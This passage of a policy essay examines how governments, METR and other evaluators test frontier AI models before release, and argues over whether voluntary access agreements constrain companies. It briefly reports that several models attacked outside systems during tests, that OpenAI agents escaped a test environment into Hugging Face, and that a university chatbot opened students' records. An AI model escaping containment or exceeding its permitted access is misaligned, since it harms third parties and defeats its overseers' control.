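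METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it, which makes the redactions easier to accept. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of a system card that mentions government testing seldom learn that much about what is missing.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's August 2026 report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By publishing this under its own name, METR showed more independence in practice than the American institute had that autumn, but its disagreement did not oblige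 Anthropic to do anything.

The government agreements are tied to public releases, while METR can examine models that a company uses only internally. Early in 2026, several companies supplied their most capable internal models for a METR exercise, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an assessment of each company as a whole, which METR designed to repeat periodically, regardless of product launches. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Since several models attacked outside systems during tests, a review at launch may come too late.

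Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Unlike a government institute, a private group ordinarily lacks the secret knowledge needed to judge how much a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and it cannot brief a cabinet on a classified threat.

A company may still be tempted to treat private evaluators as a substitute for government ones. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September, but the British institute did not. The White House may have been responsible for the institute's absence, but Anthropic could truthfully say that an independent evaluator had examined the model.

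### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce and Goodfire specialise in methods for understanding what happens inside a model.

Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can request that an assessor delay publication. The assessor can refuse, but may find it awkward to do so if it wants to keep its access. If a critical report comes out a month after a launch, customers will have used the model for that month without knowing the findings.

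The agreed scope matters even more, because an assessor studying deception might be free to publish everything it finds but not be allowed to examine the problem that worries OpenAI's own staff. Four assessors with different specialities reduce this risk if their scopes together cover the important questions.

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research assessed GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July 2026 and had access to pre-release versions, according to its *Scheming research*. Under the November agreements, such work takes place inside the company, and assessors should be able to see more than a model's answers.

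Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it may be able to notice if one manages a risk much worse than the other. But very few organisations can do this work, and all of them need invitations from the same few developers. Neither company has promised to hold back a model if an embedded evaluator objects.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it has stricter requirements for those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

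The law requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they launch it, summarizing their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

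SB 53 makes part of what companies had promised voluntarily a legal requirement. A large developer that published its report weeks after launching a covered model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI with Grok 4, would now risk a fine. But the law does not require a company to give anyone access to its model. A company can report that no outside evaluator took part and launch the model the same day. It can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

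An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring annual outside audits and barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, a month after Anthropic and OpenAI signed their American testing agreements.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban.

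New York will also have an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That could give the state some expertise of its own and help it recognise misleading reports. The office will have no power to demand an unreleased model for testing or to stop a launch.

Both laws should still apply if a company changes its mind. But they are more vulnerable to federal action, since Congress could override them, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

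### The European Union's AI Act

European law comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

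The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the company's documents are not enough to show compliance or when the Commission is investigating a risk at European level. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No British or American testing agreement has a comparable clause.

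However, the Act does not establish routine government testing before release, and a company can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the Commission's approval. The Commission's powers suit investigations that officials have a reason to open, and it will need very good technical staff to use them well.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time it goes on the market, with a short delay allowed in some circumstances.

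Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies. A company that ignores a British memorandum has no such legal obligation.

The European Commission can keep a model out of the European market, but it cannot prevent a launch in the United States. A company that objects to a demand from the Commission might release its model everywhere except Europe. That would protect Europeans from some risks, but it would do little to stop a hacker elsewhere from using the model against them.

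### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law requires developers to let the government test frontier models before release. By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to change this, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

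The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still act against a dangerous model, but a company might find it hard to know in advance which models would count as dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the present agreements let a company launch unless somebody persuades it not to.

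The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to do the kind of work METR does at Anthropic, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028.

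Any of the three would meet more of the conditions than the existing American agreements do. But the American institute is already part of the Commerce Department, and it still lost a director after four days and received an order to stop publishing. A new regulator in the same department would need its own protection against such interference. Without it, the government might have the power to block a model but no evaluator that the public could trust to advise it.

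### Britain's promised law

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans for legislation, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable requirements but did not announce a bill. It repeated the commitment in January 2025 and also promised to make the institute permanent.

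Parliament has passed neither a statute making the institute permanent nor binding requirements on developers. Such a statute would protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close or absorb it, but the institute would still have to ask companies for their models unless binding requirements gave it a right to them.

In July 2026, Narayan defended voluntary access before MPs, saying that it worked. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access.

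### The arrangements compared

The table covers the terms and laws as they stood in early December 2026. The last row describes what the three American bills would do if Congress passed them.

| Arrangement | Right to the model | Means to establish and report facts | Consequences for a release | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British testing agreements | No | Strong; the institute publishes much of its work | None required | Weak; access lapsed in September 2026 |
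| American testing agreements | No | Able staff, small budget, halted reports on American models | None in the public terms | Survived one change of government, on revised terms |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework | None in the order | A president can revoke it |
| White House accord | No; the company picks an auditor | Audit of controls, no stated duty to publish | None | Rests on the signatories' goodwill |
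| METR at Anthropic | No | Deep access and no veto, but heavy redactions so far | None | Depends on Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No | Agreed scope, with redactions and possible delays | None | Depends on OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | No | The company reports on itself, with fines for violations | Report due by launch | Strong, unless Congress or a court intervenes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Company reports and a state oversight office | No power to block | Strong, with the same exception |
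| EU AI Act | Yes, in an investigation | Commission can demand information and appoint experts | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in Europe | Strong, unless the EU amends it |
| Three bills in Congress | Government evaluations | Depends on the new regulator's independence | Government could block a model | Stronger than an agreement, once law |

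## The arguments over whether the agreements are a check or a courtesy

Critics and defenders of the agreements mostly accept the same facts but disagree about how much the institutes' lack of legal power matters. The dispute has also become part of an older quarrel among people worried about AI over whether anyone should work with the companies at all.

### The argument that the agreements are a courtesy

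The critics' argument has four premises:

1. No institute could compel a company to give it access.
2. Companies shared their models when it suited them.
3. The institutes' findings did not stop releases.
4. Governments rewrote the arrangement at will.

Critics conclude that the agreements do not constrain the companies, but hardly anyone has made the whole argument in one place. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by Gabriel Alfour (2026), an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest, leaving out only the governments' part.

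Critics have complained about the British institute's lack of legal power almost since it was founded. Early in 2024 one told PoliticsHome that the government was "reliant on the goodwill" of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, and should act before they stopped cooperating. Later that year a House of Commons committee reported that the institute could not get some developers' models. It wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee considered a refusal a breach of the Bletchley agreement, although the published statement from Bletchley contains no promise to give anyone a model. After the White House's request of September 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute still had no power to compel companies and that their goodwill was no longer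 certain.

The problem also occurs outside government. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university's chatbot and finding that it had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault without officially recording it. August learned of this only because the university had chosen to hire an auditor.

But companies can be under pressure to accept testing even when no law requires it. Microsoft wrote in May 2026 that rigorous testing is essential to building trust in advanced AI systems, and a company that wants customers to trust its products has a commercial reason to let governments test them. Governments are also large customers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how badly a government can treat a supplier that refuses a request, though that dispute was not about testing.

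Governments could use reputation and public contracts to press companies to cooperate, but they have mostly chosen not to. A refusal damages a company's reputation only if people hear about it, and in January 2026, long after the committee asked for names, a British minister still declined to say which companies had shared their latest models. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind also rules out rewarding or punishing the company through public contracts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that outside audits at least increase transparency and so push developers to put safety first. That works when the results are published, but results from the American institute's tests of American models mostly no longer are.

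The claim that companies shared models when it suited them is hard to test, because a critic can say that sharing any given model must have suited the company. The best evidence against the claim would be a company that shared a model despite a real disadvantage to itself. There is some evidence of this kind, since Anthropic gave evaluators versions without safeguards, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of embarrassing faults. But no company is publicly known to have postponed a launch because an institute needed more time, and several gave very little time when a launch was close. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, holds that voluntary self-governance breaks down under competitive pressure. It also credits the British institute with a level of access that no other independent body has achieved.

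The American list grew from two companies in 2024 to five by 2026, which weakens the critics' argument that companies take part only while it is convenient. If that were so, some should have left as the models became more valuable and the tests more intrusive. The Next Web pointed out that Google's, Microsoft's and xAI's models had not previously been subject to American government review before release.

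Signing an agreement requires little of a company, though. Anthropic had agreements with both governments when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access. The share of major releases that reached the institutes in time for proper tests would be a better measure than the number of signatures, but nobody outside the companies and governments can calculate it.

Alfour knew of no company that had ever been forced to do anything because of an outside evaluation, and he believed that no evaluation had blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which grades several forms of AI governance, reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It rated the companies' voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six criteria and "strained" on the other two, and held that no institution could compel a leading developer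 to change, delay or withdraw a release.

The broader version of that claim was out of date within months. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recalls that in June two of Anthropic's models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the American government. American officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and since August the European Commission has been able to order a model off the European market. The narrower claim about the institutes has held up better, because no public evidence establishes that an institute's findings caused either American intervention.

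Defenders can answer that repairs before release are effects too. If an evaluator finds a hole in a safeguard and the company closes it before launch, nobody has a reason to delay the release. An institute might therefore never delay a release, whether the company followed all its recommendations or ignored them. To tell which, outsiders would need a case in which evaluators asked for a delay and the company had to decide whether to accept it, and no such case is public. The repairs of 2025 show that the agreements changed what companies did, which is more than Alfour allows, but they don't show that an institute could have obtained those changes from an unwilling company.

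The last premise rests mainly on the White House's treatment of both institutes in 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the British institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted, even though it regained permission after 17 days. However, the American agreements, memoranda that no court could enforce, survived a change of administration that ended a stronger rule, the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order. An executive order is the easiest kind of binding rule to undo, though, and the memoranda may have lasted because they contained little for a new administration to dislike.

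The government's ability to rewrite an agreement is also weaker evidence about the companies than critics need. It makes the agreement unreliable, but the companies might still feel bound by the current version. In 2026 the White House restrained OpenAI and Anthropic more than either institute ever had.

Whether the critics' conclusion follows depends on what "constrain" means. If a constraint has to work on a company that objects, the lack of any power to compel access or delay a release is nearly enough to establish their conclusion, and the past lapses only illustrate it. If a constraint only has to change what a company does, the argument fails because of the repairs. Some of the dispute is therefore about what people expected from the agreements.

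### The argument that they are a lasting check

The defenders' argument is shorter:

1. The agreements survived.
2. They spread and became expected practice.
3. They built the expertise that a law would need.

Some defenders conclude from this that the agreements are already a lasting check. Others conclude only that they are becoming one, which is easier to defend.

British ministers have defended voluntary access most consistently. Narayan said that it worked. When asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed to its research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, according to Parallel Parliament. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it regulated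 alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Reynolds has a serious practical point, since most of these models come from American companies that could launch in Britain late or not at all. But if he is right, Britain keeps its access partly by not insisting on it, which fits a courtesy better than a check.

American officials and companies have stressed the usefulness of the work. In announcing the American institute's new agreements in May 2026, NIST presented them as a way to expand the institute's "work in the public interest". Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* was more cautious about the original two agreements in 2024, calling them a significant step towards transparency whose practical implications remained to be seen. It took the repeated promises in Britain and America as a sign of growing consensus.

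Supporters of the 2024 agreements wanted the government to see new models early and the public to get an independent account of them. The agreements survived, but by late 2026 the American institute tested mainly for national security and had largely stopped publishing. The government's early access survived and may even have grown stronger, but very little was left in Washington of the independent public account, the part that would help outsiders judge the companies.

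The case for continuity is stronger in Britain, where the institute dropped some subjects but kept its methods, most of its mission and its habit of publishing. The September lapse was short. The Straits Times interpreted the American reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international work on AI safety, but it could also have happened only because the British government complained effectively.

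Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. They say that other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests. The White House could not have ended this influence in September by asking two companies to hold back their models.

People's reactions to a missed test are better evidence that testing is expected than the number of institutes is. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without early British testing, the company maintained that it had kept its promises. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, newspapers reported the omission. In 2022 nobody would have noticed, because no government safety institute existed. Companies are also discussing how to test one another's models more formally, and *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht,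 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of an essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed an American-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA, a model for people who admire voluntary regulation, is run by the brokerage industry, but American law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. An AI testing body without that legal backing and supervision would have to rely on companies to accept its findings, and one that replaced government testing could leave the public worse off. Think tank researchers disagreed over the same problem when six companies signed the White House accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the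 libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought self-regulation was in many ways a positive step but saw unanswered questions. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that self-regulation would need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Voluntary norms can hold without a statute. A commenter on an essay about the AI safety community gave two examples: the moratorium on some genetic engineering that biologists agreed on in 1975, and the technical standards that email providers use against abuse. Both are good examples, but in each case someone could penalize people who ignored the norm. Most of the biologists depended on public research grants, and a large email provider can reject messages that don't meet its standards. By contrast, a company that skips an institute's tests can still sell its model to anyone.

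The argument from expertise looks stronger because it doesn't depend on the agreements controlling anyone today. A law on dangerous models would need people who can recognise one, and on this view the institutes can learn to do that while testing is still voluntary. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how they could grow into this role. Companies would first have to share their own test results. The institutes and other independent evaluators would then do more of the testing, with access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Eventually a regulator could use their results to authorise a release, or require more tests, further training or better safeguards first.

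Training evaluators through these agreements is valuable only if it leads to a law, and having skilled evaluators can become a reason to postpone one. Alfour argues that evaluations have drawn attention and money away from regulation. British ministers have repeatedly presented the institute's success as a reason not to legislate, which gives his argument some support. Events elsewhere don't support it, since California and New York passed laws during the same years and the European code of practice calls for its signatories to use independent evaluators. One person who replied to Alfour believed that evaluators had helped get such laws passed.

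Even the agreements' defenders do not claim that testing is enough. In late September, Narayan told *Fortune* that the risks had grown and that countries needed to strengthen their own defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

### Reformists and abolitionists

In the AI safety community, reformists work with AI companies to make them safer by testing models, researching safeguards or helping write company policies. Abolitionists think the companies should not be building these models, at least until someone can show that the models are safe. The two groups often fear the same disasters, which is why they argue so much about tactics.

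The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a similar distinction in October 2025 in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*. He described one camp that wants its own company or country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely and before others do, and another, his own, that wants nobody to race towards it. Tegmark observed that the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second tends to want binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft.

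Many readers disliked the division between reformists and abolitionists. One wanted to pursue international coordination but also invest in safety in case that failed, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI wanted thoughtful regulation but feared that a ban would drive development into secrecy. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, called the framing counterproductive. These objections matter for the access agreements because someone's opinion of the agreements is a poor guide to which camp they are in. Plenty of reformists want laws, and some abolitionists find evaluations useful.

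Alfour's abolitionist case goes beyond the agreements' lack of legal force. He argues that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong people. In his view, if experts disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the company should have to show that it won't. Under the present system, the company may proceed until someone else finds a danger. He also doubts the evaluators' independence. Many of them used to work at the companies they test, and the companies decide whether and when they get access. Insiders told him that they could not criticise a company publicly without losing that access.

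He quotes METR's chief executive, who said in an interview that she would not describe METR's work up to then as "meaningful oversight". METR's position has improved since then, and in 2026 it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's risk assessment. The British institute has also published unflattering results about companies whose models it needs access to. But neither example shows how many criticisms evaluators chose not to make.

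Alfour's readers argued about the shared background of evaluators and company staff. One compared the situation to finance, where regulators hire people from Wall Street because few others understand the business, and thought critics should judge evaluators by what they do. Another replied that people from one social circle share beliefs and blind spots even when they behave honestly, and wanted at least some competent evaluators from outside it. The second reader seems right, though competent outsiders are scarce.

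Other abolitionists compare the AI industry with the fossil fuel industry. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US argued in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it control the story. The same article describes a fear of "safetywashing", in which companies use safety work to look responsible while building ever more powerful models. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* imagines environmentalists and oil companies as one friendly community whose members go to the same parties, and compares this to the close ties between AI safety researchers and AI developers. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers helped three leading companies advance "under the banner of safety".

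Most of this evidence concerns researchers who work for the companies or help improve their models. A government evaluator who breaks a safeguard is doing a different job. The comparison applies to the institutes only if their approval, or their mere presence, makes people trust the companies more than they should. That could happen, particularly when a system card mentions a government test but not how short it was.

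To get from "the agreements were weak" to "engagement fails", an abolitionist has to add several steps:

1. The agreements gave the institutes no power over the companies.
2. They are a fair sample of what people can achieve by working with the companies.
3. The repairs they produced did less good than the agreements did harm, by making the companies look responsible and delaying laws.
4. The same people and money would have achieved more in opposition.
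5. Therefore engagement fails.

The public record supports only the starting point of these arguments. The agreements may be a poor guide to what governments could obtain, because the governments asked for so little. A government that demanded a minimum testing period and the right to publish might have got both, but the published terms give no sign that any government tried. Whether the agreements did more good than harm is even harder to estimate, because it depends on how many attacks the repaired safeguards prevented and what legislators would have done if no institute had existed.

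ControlAI offers some evidence about how well opposition works. It has campaigned among British parliamentarians for stricter rules, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* describes its appeal to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against such rules. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) explains the group's reasoning that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the danger of extinction from superintelligence, so campaigners should simply tell them. The plan is reasonable, but in December 2026 Britain still had no binding law and the business secretary was arguing against one. If the lack of a law counts against the evaluators, it should count somewhat against the campaigners too, though they have had less time.

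The reformist inference from "the agreements lasted" to "engagement works" has gaps as well:

1. The agreements lasted and spread.
2. They lasted because they were useful, and not because they asked for so little.
3. The access and skill they produced will become real power over dangerous releases, through law or very strong custom.
4. This will happen before a model causes a disaster that nobody can reverse.
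5. Therefore engagement works.

Here too, the record shows only the beginning. It also gives some evidence that the agreements are useful, since companies probably wouldn't have stayed in daily contact with evaluators who found nothing. But a useful arrangement may still last only because it never requires the companies to give up much. The best evidence for the reformists would be a company that delayed a release for a long time on an institute's advice and still shared its next model.

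The claim that skill will lead to power is a prediction. One of Alfour's critics defended it with the history of the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1962 Congress greatly strengthened the agency's power to demand proof before a drug went on sale. Earlier laws had laid the groundwork, but the change also took public outrage over a disaster. The critic hoped that evaluators could lay the same groundwork for AI much faster.

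Abolitionists can accept that history and draw the opposite lesson. After a drug disaster, society can still pass a better law. If the first great AI disaster might leave no society able to do that, waiting for public outrage is a very bad plan, however well the evaluators have prepared. Reformists have much more reason to be patient if they think early disasters will probably be limited or that smaller incidents will provide enough warning. The history of the access agreements can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how dangerous future models will be.

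Testing before release may also come too late. Alfour notes that many forecasters expect the greatest risks during development, before there is anything to release. August describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the company Hugging Face, and writes that internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside OpenAI found out. Even a perfect agreement about releases would not have given outsiders the right to see those signs. Reformists could ask for earlier access, as METR now has at Anthropic. Abolitionists could answer that such access still lets development continue.

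August accepts the courtesy argument but is not an abolitionist. She wants governments to register frontier models before deployment, set legal deadlines for incident reports and require independent audits that extend to test environments. These measures would not depend on a company's permission or require it to slow down.

Abolitionists may also need the institutes more than their criticism suggests. Alfour argues that evaluations make sense only where the law forbids dangerous systems. If such a law passed, someone would have to determine which systems it covered, and most of the people with experience in this would be the evaluators he wants funders to stop supporting.
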